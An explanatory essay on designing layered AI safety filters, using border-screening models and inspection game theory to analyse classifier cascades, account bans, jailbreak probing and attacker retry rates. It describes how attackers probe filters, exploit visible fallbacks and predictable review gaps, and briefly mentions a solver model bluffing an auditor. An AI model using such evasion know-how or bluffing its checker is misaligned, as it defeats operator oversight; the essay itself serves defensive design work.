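# Designing layered AI safety filters against adversaries who can probe and adapt to them

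## How layered filters work and what border and airport screening can teach about them

Companies that offer large language models to the public surround them with filters, software that reads what a user sends, what the model answers, or both, and blocks the answer if it looks like help with something seriously dangerous, such as a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. No single filter catches everything, so companies run several in sequence and count on one to stop what another misses. The people they most want to keep out are persistent. They reword a request, note which versions fail, and try again from another account. A prompt that gets past the filters is called a jailbreak.

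Airports and seaports faced the same design problem much earlier. They have to find a few dangerous items among a great many ordinary ones, they cannot search everything by hand, and their opponents study the procedure. Operations researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. The theory of inspection games, a related branch of game theory, treats the inspector and the smuggler as players who each anticipate the other. Few papers apply this work directly to AI filters. Much of it carries over with only the names changed, but some of it fails badly, mostly because a failed attempt on a chatbot has so few consequences for the attacker.

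### One exchange, from prompt to account ban

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how an exchange (a user's message and the model's answer) passes through the model's safeguards.

The first layer is the model, which OpenAI trains to refuse dangerous requests. If that training works, nothing further has to happen. For biology, the company does this training separately from that of its other safeguards to "decorrelate" them, so that a trick that defeats one should be less likely to defeat the next.

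If the model starts to answer, an activation probe may check the numbers the model computes internally as it produces text. The probe is a small classifier, and it adds very little computation because it reuses those numbers. In higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern pauses the output while a separate check examines the content and either blocks the rest or lets it resume.

Every conversation also goes through a two-part monitor. A fast topical classifier flags content about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity, whether or not it is harmful. Flagged content goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify answers within a taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

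The last layers work after the fact, on accounts instead of single exchanges. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, put it under stricter settings, suspend it or ban it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) groups all the layers into model refusals, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption", with a response team on duty around the clock for newly found jailbreaks.

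A filter can pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a classifier fires on a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. An honest user still gets some answer, so a mistaken block does less harm. But users can see the switch, so an attacker can use it to look for the filter's boundary.

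### Rates and arrangements

The detection rate of a stage, or of a whole system, is the share of harmful exchanges it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. *Large Scale LP Model for Finding Optimal Container Inspection Strategies* (Boros, Fedzhora and colleagues, 2006) uses the same two measures for cargo, as the expected fractions of bad and good containers that inspectors open by hand. Most stages give each exchange a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate is almost meaningless without its false-alarm rate.

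The base rate is the share of all exchanges that are harmful. It is a property of the traffic, not the filter, and it strongly affects what share of the filter's blocks are correct.

A designer can arrange filter stages in two ways. In a block-on-any system, every layer checks the exchange and any layer can block it. A harmful exchange has to get past all of them, and adding a layer can raise the detection rate and the false-alarm rate but cannot lower either. In an escalation cascade, a first stage that uses little compute screens everything and sends only what it flags to a more compute-intensive stage, which decides. A harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it, so the cascade misses more than a block-on-any system, but it uses much less compute and raises far fewer false alarms. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares escalation to passing a doubtful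 case to a manager. The first stage can flag generously because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Real systems combine block-on-any filtering with cascades. In OpenAI's design, either the trained refusals or the monitor can stop an answer, so together they form a block-on-any system. The monitor is itself a cascade.

### What carries over

Boros and colleagues model a port where contraband is "extremely rare", each of a handful of sensors costs something to run, and a manual check costs considerably more than any of them. After each reading, a container is released, sent to another sensor, or opened, so the system is a cascade with branches. The average cost per container is the sum of each sensor's cost times the share of containers that reach it, plus the cost of a manual opening times the share of good containers opened. Bad containers are left out because there are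 too few to affect the total. Nothing in the formula is specific to cargo, so it works equally well for calculating the average cost of an AI cascade.

The innocent majority is just as large in physical screening. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) examined the American system for flagging airline passengers at a time when more than 639 million people a year passed through the country's airports. The system flagged between 3% and 8% of the passengers on a flight. For shipping, Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, assumed that government software would classify 97% of harmless containers as trusted. They modelled eleven layers of security, from paperwork through quick passive scans and slower imaging to a team of five people who open the container. In their model, the government chooses its testing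 strategy first and the smugglers respond to it, which is roughly the position of a company that releases a filter and then sees how people respond.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, modelled an airport checkpoint where everyone gets primary screening and some passengers get a more thorough secondary search. If the secondary search is no better at finding weapons than the primary one, then choosing the right passengers for it achieves nothing. Likewise, escalating an input in a cascade of AI safety filters helps only as much as the more intensive stage improves on the earlier one.

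The US government kept its passenger profile secret, but passengers know whether someone has searched their bags. Chakrabarti and Strauss pointed out that a group could therefore send members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing prohibited, and learn which of them the system did not select for a search. This is called probing, which means making attempts in order to learn how the filters respond. (It is unrelated to activation probes.) An attacker can probe an AI filter in the same way by sending variants of a prompt and watching which ones fail.

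Martonosi and Barnett extended the earlier argument to include the deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which an attacker still thinks an attack is worthwhile. A checkpoint that would catch three attackers in four may prevent nearly all attacks if a one-in-four chance of success is too low for most attackers to try.

Practical advice on airport security also applies to AI filters. The Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, written for the US Congress in 2014, lists the features that specialists want in airport security. They include layers "relatively independent and isolated from one another", some random assignment to make the system harder for adversaries to test, and the ability to change at short notice. OpenAI's separate training of its safeguards is consistent with the first of these, though airport security may not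 have inspired it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A smuggler loses a lot by failing. In the model of Wein and colleagues, a group that sets up its own shipping company needs at least two years of trouble-free business to gain certified status, and being caught early can send it back to the start. Attackers can retry an AI filter much sooner. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's filter systems in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, or nearly two a minute. An attacker who kept losing accounts would go slower than these invited testers, but would still retry so much faster than a smuggler that deterrence has to work differently. A 1% chance of success would deter almost anyone who faces prison on failure, but not someone who can try again in thirty seconds. For an attacker who can retry that quickly,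 the deterrence threshold makes sense only for a whole campaign, weighed against the hours it takes.

User accounts are also easier to replace than people. Chakrabarti and Strauss's argument depends on a group having many members whom the system rates independently of one another. Martonosi and Barnett doubted both conditions, because real groups are limited in size and intelligence services may notice that the members are connected. The first doubt is much weaker for user accounts, but the second still has some force because accounts that one person opens may share payment details or habits, which an operator can look for.

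Attacks on filters can also be copied. A smuggler who gets one container through has moved only that container, but someone who finds a working jailbreak has a piece of text, or a recipe for producing one, that they can reuse or post. The worst kind is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI includes reusable jailbreaks in its threat model and prioritizes the broadly reusable ones.

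Being able to change a filter quickly helps the defender. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought the airline profile was probably static for long periods, because the Department of Justice certified it only periodically. An AI company can deploy a finished filter to all its users overnight, though building one takes longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

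Border inspectors can open a suspicious box to see what is inside, but AI filters have no equivalent check. Boros and colleagues treat this manual check as 100% effective, so all the errors that matter happen before it. Whether a text is harmful is a matter of judgement, so the final stage of an AI system also makes mistakes. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Some harm also spans several exchanges, so per-exchange detection rates don't measure it. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole.

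### A worked example

A hypothetical service with an escalation cascade handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of one in 10,000. Stage one uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. Stage two checks only the exchanges that stage one flags and uses 100 units on each. It flags 90% of the harmful exchanges it checks and 1% of the harmless ones, and the service blocks whatever stage two flags.

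| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive in a day | 100 | 999,900 |
| Go on to stage two | 95 | 49,995 |
| Blocked | 85.5 | about 500 |
| Reach the user | 14.5 | about 999,400 |

The system's detection rate is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Multiplying the rates is valid even if the two stages' errors are correlated, because the 90% applies only to harmful exchanges that stage one passes on. The false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. Screening costs 1 unit for every exchange and another 100 for the roughly 5% that reach stage two, so the average is about 6 units per exchange. Sending everything to stage two would cost 100 units per exchange.

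The traffic figures are realistic. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%. The detection rates and the base rate have no comparable data behind them. In a real service, the base rate would be hard to know because a harmful exchange that gets through triggers no alarm.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, only about one block in seven is correct, because the base rate of harmful exchanges is low. The service blocks about 585 exchanges a day, of which 85.5 are harmful. If only 10 exchanges a day were harmful and the filters stayed the same, about one block in sixty would be correct.

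Without stage one, the system would be worse in most respects. If stage two screened everything at the same rates, it would catch 90 harmful exchanges instead of 85.5 but block nearly 10,000 harmless ones instead of 500. This comparison probably overstates the cascade's advantage somewhat, because the harmless exchanges that stage one flags are the odd-looking ones. A second stage that wrongly flags 1% of those would likely flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

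### From one attempt to ten

The per-attempt evasion rate is the chance that one harmful attempt passes the whole system. In the example it is 14.5%: stage one misses 5% of harmful exchanges, and stage two misses another 9.5%. The campaign success rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once over all attempts and accounts. If the evasion rate is *e* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so

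campaign success rate = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* at 14.5%, this gives 54% after five attempts, 79% after ten and 96% after twenty. To keep the chance of success over ten attempts to 10%, the designer would need an evasion rate of about 1%, which means detecting 99% of harmful exchanges instead of 85.5%.

Evaluators have begun to report results in this form. OpenAI gives an attacker *n* attempts against its model and counts the defence as successful only if all *n* fail. It tested two models on 1,810 prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The attacks were collected by Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools. The estimated chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally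 hard, 8.5% over fifteen attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. But the result would also be 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in about one scenario in twelve and never in the others.

That ambiguity is the problem with the formula. Boros and colleagues assume that a container measured twice gives the same reading twice, because nearly all the randomness comes from the container's contents rather than the sensor. Filters similarly give the same text much the same score each time. An attacker who sent one message ten times to a perfectly repeatable system would have a 14.5% chance of success, not 79%. A language model's answers vary, so a filter that scores those answers will not give exactly the same result each time, and the attacker's actual chance lies somewhere between the two figures.

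Differences between attackers also lower the share who succeed at least once over repeated attempts. Suppose the 14.5% is an average over a skilled tenth who succeed on 95% of attempts and a remainder who succeed on about 5.6%. After ten attempts, about 49% of all attackers have succeeded at least once, well short of 79%. The lower figure offers little reassurance, because the skilled tenth have a method that nearly always works and the others can copy it.

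Learning has the opposite effect. The formula applies one fixed evasion rate to all ten attempts, so it cannot represent an adaptive attacker, who changes tactics in response to what the filters do and should have better odds on the tenth attempt than on the first.

The number of successes an attacker needs also matters. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If each attempt independently has a 14.5% chance of success, the chance of at least three successes in ten attempts is only 17%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because an attacker who finds one can use it for every step.

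Banning an account after a blocked attempt prevents further attempts from that account. If the invented service banned an account at its first block, an attacker making ten attempts would lose between eight and nine accounts on average, and buying new accounts would become the main cost of an attempt. But only one block in seven is correct, so if each block fell on a different account, the same rule would ban about 500 harmless users a day.

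## Setting the inspection rate: the inspection game and the evasion rate it predicts

The formula for the campaign success rate takes the attacker's persistence as given. In practice, people decide whether to attack partly by judging their chances, and an operator decides how much to check partly by guessing how many people attack. An inspection game models the two decisions together. This matters for any check that costs too much to run on every exchange, such as a large classifier or a human reviewer. An activation probe takes so little compute that an operator can run it on every exchange and doesn't need to choose an inspection rate.

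### The game and its equilibrium

The attacker chooses whether to send a harmful request, and the operator chooses whether to check the exchange without knowing what the attacker chose. The attacker gains *g* if the attack succeeds and loses *L* if a check detects it, where *L* could be anything from the price of an account to a prison sentence. Each check costs the operator *c* and detects a harmful exchange with probability *d*. A harmful exchange does harm *H* unless a check detects it.

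| | Operator checks | Operator does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks | attacker: (1 − *d*)*g* − *dL*; operator: −*c* − (1 − *d*)*H* | attacker: *g*; operator: −*H* |
| Attacker holds off | attacker: 0; operator: −*c* | attacker: 0; operator: 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the operator always checked, and checked well, the attacker would hold off, and the operator would do better to stop checking. If the operator then stopped, the attacker would attack. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, both sides act at random with particular probabilities. Each side's probability must make the other indifferent between its two options, or the other would stop randomizing.

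Suppose the operator checks a share *q* of exchanges. An attack then fails with probability *qd*, and its average value to the attacker is *g* − *qd*(*g* + *L*). Setting that to zero gives

inspection rate *q* = *g* / (*d*(*g* + *L*)).

Suppose a share *p* of exchanges are attacks. A check averts *pdH* of harm on average and costs *c*, so the operator is indifferent when

attack rate *p* = *c* / (*dH*).

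An attack succeeds with probability 1 − *qd*, which at this inspection rate comes to *L*/(*g* + *L*). That is the per-attempt evasion rate the game predicts. Multiplying it by the attack rate gives

rate of successful attacks = (*c* / (*dH*)) × *L* / (*g* + *L*).

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) solves a closely related game with imperfect detection and finds the same inspection rate.

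In an invented example, an attacker gains 1 from a success and loses 4 from a failure. Each check costs the operator 1, detects 80% of the attacks it is run on, and averts harm of 1,000 when it detects one. The operator then checks 25% of exchanges, 0.125% of exchanges are attacks, and 0.1% are successful attacks. Four in five attacks therefore succeed, despite the check's 80% detection rate. A system can let this many attacks through without being badly run, because if the operator checked any more often, attackers would stop attacking and the extra checks would find nothing.

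The operator's average loss is 1.25 per exchange, with 0.25 from checks and 1.0 from successful attacks. In general, the loss is *c*/*d*.

The base rate of harmful exchanges, which the earlier worked example treated as fixed, is an outcome of this game. If there are enough willing attackers, it settles at the level where checking is just worth its cost. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, add an honest majority to a similar game about computer intrusions. Honest users never attack, and dishonest users attack just often enough to bring the overall rate up to the same level. If there are too few dishonest users to reach it, they all attack and the firm never checks. With the values above, the cut-off is 0.125% of traffic. Only 0.01% of traffic was harmful in the earlier invented service, so random checks would be worthwhile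 there only if the harm averted were at least 12,500 times the cost of a check, as it could well be for help with a biological weapon.

### The paradox of penalties

Suppose a failed attack costs the attacker 9 instead of 4. The inspection rate falls from 25% to 12.5%. The attack rate stays at 0.125%, because nothing in *c*/(*dH*) has changed. Successful attacks rise slightly, from 0.1% of exchanges to 0.1125%, because the operator checks less. The operator saves 0.125 on checks but suffers 0.125 more harm, so the loss is still 1.25.

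George Tsebelis, a political scientist, drew attention to this paradox of penalties in the late 1980s in writing about crime and policing. Harsher penalties make offenders more cautious, so inspectors check less often, and in equilibrium the second effect exactly cancels the first. To lower the attack rate in this model, the operator has to make checks cheaper or better, or stand to lose more from each missed attack, as it would if a law fined operators for them.

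The result holds only if the operator gains nothing from the penalty itself. In the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues solve, the inspector keeps the fine, so a higher fine makes inspection more rewarding and lowers the violation rate. An AI company collects no fine when it bans an account, but it does avoid any further harm from that account, so a ban that really removes an attacker has some of the same effect.

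Several laboratory experiments have tested the prediction. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz, then half of them could steal from one another while the other half could inspect them. A thief gained 5 points per theft. The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the second experiment reversed the order of the fines. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it found a theft. In equilibrium, the higher fine should have cut the inspection rate from 83% to 20% and left the theft rate at 50%.

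Inspections fell by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. People inspected more and stole less than in equilibrium under the high fine, and did the reverse under the low fine. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not perfectly strategic. Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) reports the same pattern and adds that people learned slowly. The two papers have the same design and number of participants, so they are probably not independent evidence.

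The game likewise predicts that paying inspectors more for each catch should reduce crime without increasing inspections. Rauhut tested this with 200 people in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015). Crime fell as predicted, but inspections increased. In both cases, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, which they should not do in equilibrium.

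*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports a newer and larger experiment, though it is a looser test of the inspection game. It put 675 people into groups of three, in which one person could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross and another chose the probability of detection and paid for it. The potential taker saw the penalty but not the detection probability. Where someone had chosen the penalty deliberately, higher penalties came with more detection, the opposite of what the inspection game predicts. Potential takers' guesses about detection hardly changed with the penalty, yet fewer of them took the points when the penalty was high. The people who chose the detection probability earned nothing for catching a taker, so they did not face the incentives that produce the paradox.

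Given these results, I would not expect the exact cancellation to hold for AI filters either. But the laboratory offenders were ordinary people who stole about half the time over 30 rounds, so their behavior is weak evidence about someone who spends weeks on a jailbreak. An operator can guard against its own part in the mechanism, which is inspecting less after penalties rise. For example, the model predicts that a company that toughens its bans will then cut its review team because attacks seem less likely.

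### Behaviour away from equilibrium

The equilibrium also assumes that both sides have settled into it. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, instead let people copy peers who did better. In very large populations, crime and inspection then cycle endlessly. Crime rises while inspection is low, inspection increases in response, crime falls, and inspection drops again. The average crime rate over a cycle equals the equilibrium rate, so the paradox remains. A harsher penalty can make the peaks of crime higher.

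In finite populations, chance eventually ends the cycles, because once nobody practises a behaviour, nobody can copy it. In simulations with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, crime nearly always died out when penalties were either very high or barely larger than the gain from crime. It died out least often when penalties were in between. This restores a role for penalties, but the mechanism hardly fits a public chatbot, where new attackers arrive all the time and can reinvent any behaviour that has died out.

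Another of their results seems more relevant. When inspectors are very scarce and crime starts below the level that makes inspection worthwhile, the inspectors stop inspecting first, and eventually everyone becomes a criminal. An operator that reduces its checks because it sees few attacks is in the early stage of this process.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, found similar instability when they used an inspection game to train AI models. A solver model answers programming problems and can gain by bluffing, and an auditor model decides whether to spend resources on a closer look. The game has a mixed equilibrium of the kind derived above, but training does not in general settle there. They therefore added a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards, which cut hallucinations on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. Their designer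 controls both players' rewards, whereas a filter's operator controls only one side.

### When inspection cannot deter

The formula gives an inspection rate above 100% when *d* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*), which means that even checking every exchange would not make attacks unprofitable. Kolokoltsov and colleagues rule out the equivalent case by assumption, so that their game has the usual equilibrium. For AI filters, this assumption is the one most likely to fail.

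The table keeps the other values as before, with a success worth 1 and a check that detects 80% of attacks.

| Cost of a failed attack (*L*) | Detection needed to deter | Share of exchanges checked | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 100%, without deterring | 20% |

The last row represents an attacker whose only loss is a replaceable account worth a tenth of a success. A check would have to detect more than 91% of attacks to deter that person, and this one detects 80%, so everyone who wants to attack does. Checking may still be worthwhile because the filter blocks most of the attacks it checks. The operator should check everything as long as attacks make up more than 0.125% of the traffic. But checking no longer lowers the attack rate, which now depends on how many people are willing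 to attack.

*L*/(*g* + *L*) is the deterrence threshold for a single attempt. Retrying does not change it, at least in the simplest case. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until one attempt succeeds, with an evasion rate of *e* on every attempt. The attacker expects (1 − *e*)/*e* failures before the first success and loses *L* on each, so the campaign is profitable when *g* exceeds *L*(1 − *e*)/*e*. This is equivalent to *e* exceeding *L*/(*g* + *L*), the same threshold. Fast retrying does reduce *L*, because each failure then sets the attacker back only one more account and another minute's work.

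The earlier cascade had an evasion rate of 14.5%. By this calculation, it would deter only people who lose at least 17% of the prize on each failure. If a working jailbreak were worth $10,000 to an attacker, each failed attempt would have to cost them about $1,700. If a failure cost only $10, the evasion rate would have to be below 0.1% to deter them. An attacker who learns from failures is even harder to deter.

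### False alarms and a cheap first stage

So far a check on a harmless exchange has cost only *c*. In reality it sometimes blocks a legitimate user. Let that happen with probability *a* and cost the operator *F* each time. The operator is then indifferent about checking when the attack rate is

*p* = (*c* + *aF*) / (*dH* + *aF*).

If the false-alarm rate is 1% and a wrong block costs 100 times as much as a check, the attack rate doubles from 0.125% to 0.25%. False alarms make checking less attractive, so attacks must be more common before checking is worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues derive an equilibrium of the same form.

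False alarms often harm the user as well as the operator, as Akira Okada points out in the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* by Avenhaus and Krieger (2020). If the operator punishes innocent users at the false-alarm rate *a*, a potential attacker gains less by behaving well, and the inspection rate needed to deter attacks rises to *g*/(*d*(*g* + *L*) − *aL*). With the original values, a 1% false-alarm rate raises the required inspection rate only from 25% to 25.3%, while a 20% rate raises it to 31%.

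Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues recount, choose a false-alarm rate by splitting the game in two. The inspector first fixes a false-alarm rate and finds the test with the lowest miss rate, assuming the violator will pick the method of violation that the test is least likely to detect. This gives a worst-case miss rate for every false-alarm rate, and the larger game over whether to violate at all then determines which false-alarm rate to choose. For a filter, this means setting the threshold using detection rates against the best known attacks, because rates on typical harmful traffic would overstate how much the filter catches.

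The model of Cavusoglu and colleagues goes further and closely resembles an escalation cascade. An intrusion detection system, which is software, screens all users of a network and raises alerts about suspicious activity, but it misses some intrusions and raises some false alarms. Staff then decide which users to investigate by hand, and they can choose users the software did not flag.

The operator can run the first stage of the earlier cascade, which flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, before the costly check. If the penalty for a failed attack is 4, the operator then needs to check only about 26% of flagged exchanges and none of the others, so the costly check runs on 1.3% of traffic instead of 25%. The attack rate falls from 0.125% to about 0.007%, because a flagged exchange is far more likely than average to be harmful. Checking flagged exchanges is therefore worthwhile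 even when attacks are rare, which keeps the threat of a check believable.

The same first stage can also raise the attack rate. Suppose an attacker loses only 0.3 when an attack fails, so the system must catch 77% of attacks to deter them. Checking every flagged exchange catches 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, which is just short. The operator must therefore check some unflagged exchanges as well, but the first stage has already removed most of the harmful ones from that group. Checking the unflagged exchanges is worthwhile only if attacks are common overall, so the equilibrium attack rate rises to about 2.3%, compared with 0.125% without the first stage, if there are that many willing attackers.

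Cavusoglu and colleagues found in 2002 that a detector can increase hacking in this way for some combinations of costs and detection rates. Their later paper, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005), shows that a firm gains from a detector only if the detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. A firm that configures the detector optimally for its attackers is never worse off for having it. In the example, a threshold loose enough to flag 97% of harmful exchanges would restore the good outcome, but the first stage would also raise more false alarms.

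### Announcing the rate in advance

All of this assumes that the two sides move at the same time. The results change a great deal if the operator can commit to an inspection policy first and reveal it. Game theorists call a game with a committed first mover a Stackelberg game. In inspection games, the usual name is inspector leadership.

With the original values, if the operator announces that it will check 26% of exchanges at random, an attack is worth 1 − 0.26 × 0.8 × 5, or −0.04, to the attacker, who therefore does not attack. The operator's loss per exchange falls from 1.25 to 0.26, all of it from checks. The inspection rate has hardly changed, so nearly all the gain comes from attackers no longer attacking.

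Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties, because an operator that has committed to an inspection rate cannot inspect less often when penalties rise unless it announces a lower rate. If the penalty for failure is 9, the operator only has to announce a rate slightly above 12.5%, and deterrence costs half as much.

von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, building on work by Michael Maschler from 1966, proves when this works in a game with two choices on each side. The inspector must prefer to inspect violators and leave the law-abiding alone, and the other side must prefer to violate only when uninspected. At the equilibrium inspection rate, the inspector must also be better off if the other side obeys the rules. The inspection game above meets all these conditions as long as *d* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *L*). The attacker's average payoff is zero with or without commitment,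 so the operator's gain does not come at the attacker's expense.

The hard part is keeping to the announced rate. Once nobody attacks, checks cost money and catch nothing, so an operator short of compute will be tempted to cut back quietly. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel or similar device with verifiable probabilities, which would prevent cheating. An AI company could let an outside auditor confirm the rate, but it would also have to make the rate clear to attackers. Publicizing bans is unlikely to be enough, because people in the experiment by Friehe and colleagues did not use a visible penalty to judge the hidden chance of detection.

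The operator also has to know the attacker's payoffs, and a rate just above the equilibrium leaves no margin for error in estimating them. If a success is worth 1.1 instead of 1, an attack against the 26% policy has a small positive value, and every such attacker goes ahead. To deter attackers who value a success at up to 2, the operator would have to check 42% of exchanges. Its loss would still be only a third of the loss without commitment. But no practical rate will deter attackers who have almost nothing to lose.

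Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, study what a defender should do when it is unclear whether attackers can observe the policy. In their games, a defender spreads limited guards over several targets. Police at Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals have used software based on such models, and threat screening games extend them to checkpoints. If one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, the commitment solution and the simultaneous-move solution are the same. Payoffs are usually not exact opposites, but they prove that the best policy to commit to is still an equilibrium policy for simultaneous moves if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any smaller part of that set. The defender can then use that policy without knowing whether attackers can observe it.

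That guarantee fails when an attacker can strike several targets at once. In the researchers' simulations of such games, the commitment policy was often not part of any simultaneous-move equilibrium. Someone with several accounts can attack several domains in the same minute, so an operator cannot assume that the two solutions coincide. A defender who commits to a policy must also estimate the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker needs to know only the policy. Without commitment, the attacker must know the defender's payoffs as well, which is a lot to assume about a stranger probing a chatbot.

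*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying Stackelberg security games to AI oversight. Its case rests largely on the success of these games in physical security, where attackers cannot retry within seconds.

### A few inspections over many periods

Some checks are limited to a fixed number instead of being set as a rate. A review team might have time to examine an account's history only once a month, and have to choose the week. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem for arms control. In his model, an inspector has *m* inspections over *n* periods. The other side wants to commit one violation and can count the inspections already used. An inspection always detects a violation in the same period.

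The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the violator and a detected one −1. If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability *p*, violating in that period is worth 1 − 2*p* on average. Waiting is worth *p*, because a violator who waits can violate safely in the second period if the inspection has been used, and gains nothing if it has been saved. The two options are equally good at *p* = 1/3, so the inspector saves the inspection for the second period with probability 2/3. The violator also violates in the first period with probability 1/3 and gains 1/3 on average.

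With three periods, the inspector inspects in the first with probability 1/4 and otherwise follows the two-period solution. Overall, the inspection falls in the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4, and the third with probability 1/2. The violator's average gain rises to 1/2. For one inspection over *n* periods, the gain is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), or 82% of the full prize over ten periods. Five inspections over ten periods reduce it to about 20%, and the inspector uses one in the first period with probability 40%, slightly less than if the inspections were spread evenly.

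Von Stengel generalizes the game to a violator who may violate several times, with a different reward each time, until the inspector detects a violation. He proves that the inspector's best probabilities depend only on how many periods and inspections are left and on the size of the penalty relative to the reward. They do not depend on how many violations the other side plans or has already got away with. This is useful for filters because an operator does not know which harmful exchanges it missed. He also proves that the result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. If detection ends the game but carries no further penalty, the inspector's best plan is to make every possible set of inspection periods equally likely.

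Inspector leadership also works here, but only until the inspections run out. If the inspector commits to the same probabilities, the other side obeys the rules until then and violates in every period afterward, up to the number of violations it wants. In the two-period case, the inspector still loses 1/3 on average, entirely from cases where it used its inspection in the first period. The benefit of committing depends on how bad a detected violation is for the inspector. If it is half as bad as an undetected one, the inspector loses 2/3 without commitment and 1/3 with it.

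Dresher's violator can see each inspection, as a factory manager can, but a chatbot user usually cannot tell whether a person has read the conversation unless the review leads to a warning or a ban. Even so, if a review team has a fixed daily quota and works through flags in order of arrival, it leaves a predictable gap late in the day, which an attacker could find without seeing any reviews. Checking a constant random share of exchanges around the clock avoids the gap, though the workload then varies with traffic. Von Stengel suggests an overall inspection frequency of this kind, with public randomization, as an extension of the model that nobody had yet solved.

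## Arranging the stages: blocking on any alarm or escalating to a stronger check

The inspection game models a check as a single step with one detection rate, but real filters have several stages. The same two stages can catch more than 99% of attacks or about 85%, depending on how the operator connects them. False alarms and cost differ even more.

### Formulas for two stages

Suppose stage one flags a share *d*₁ of harmful exchanges and *a*₁ of harmless ones, and costs *c*₁ per exchange. The corresponding values for stage two are *d*₂, *a*₂ and *c*₂. The formulas below assume the stages err independently. The examples use the invented service from earlier, where stage one flags 95% of harmful and 5% of harmless exchanges at a cost of 1 per exchange, and stage two flags 90% and 1% at a cost of 100.

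| | Block-on-any system | Example | Escalation cascade | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) | 99.5% | *d*₁*d*₂ | 85.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) | 5.95% | *a*₁*a*₂ | 0.05% |
| Cost per exchange | *c*₁ + *c*₂ | 101 | *c*₁ + *fc*₂ | about 6 |

Here *f* is the share of traffic that stage one escalates. It is nearly equal to *a*₁, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

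At these thresholds, the block-on-any system would refuse almost 60,000 harmless exchanges out of a million each day. The operator would have to raise stage one's threshold until users could tolerate its false alarms, and stage one would then detect fewer attacks.

Cascades have the opposite problem, because their misses accumulate. Five independent stages that each detect 95% of attacks would together detect only 77%. The same five would miss fewer than one attack in a million if an alarm from any one of them were enough to block.

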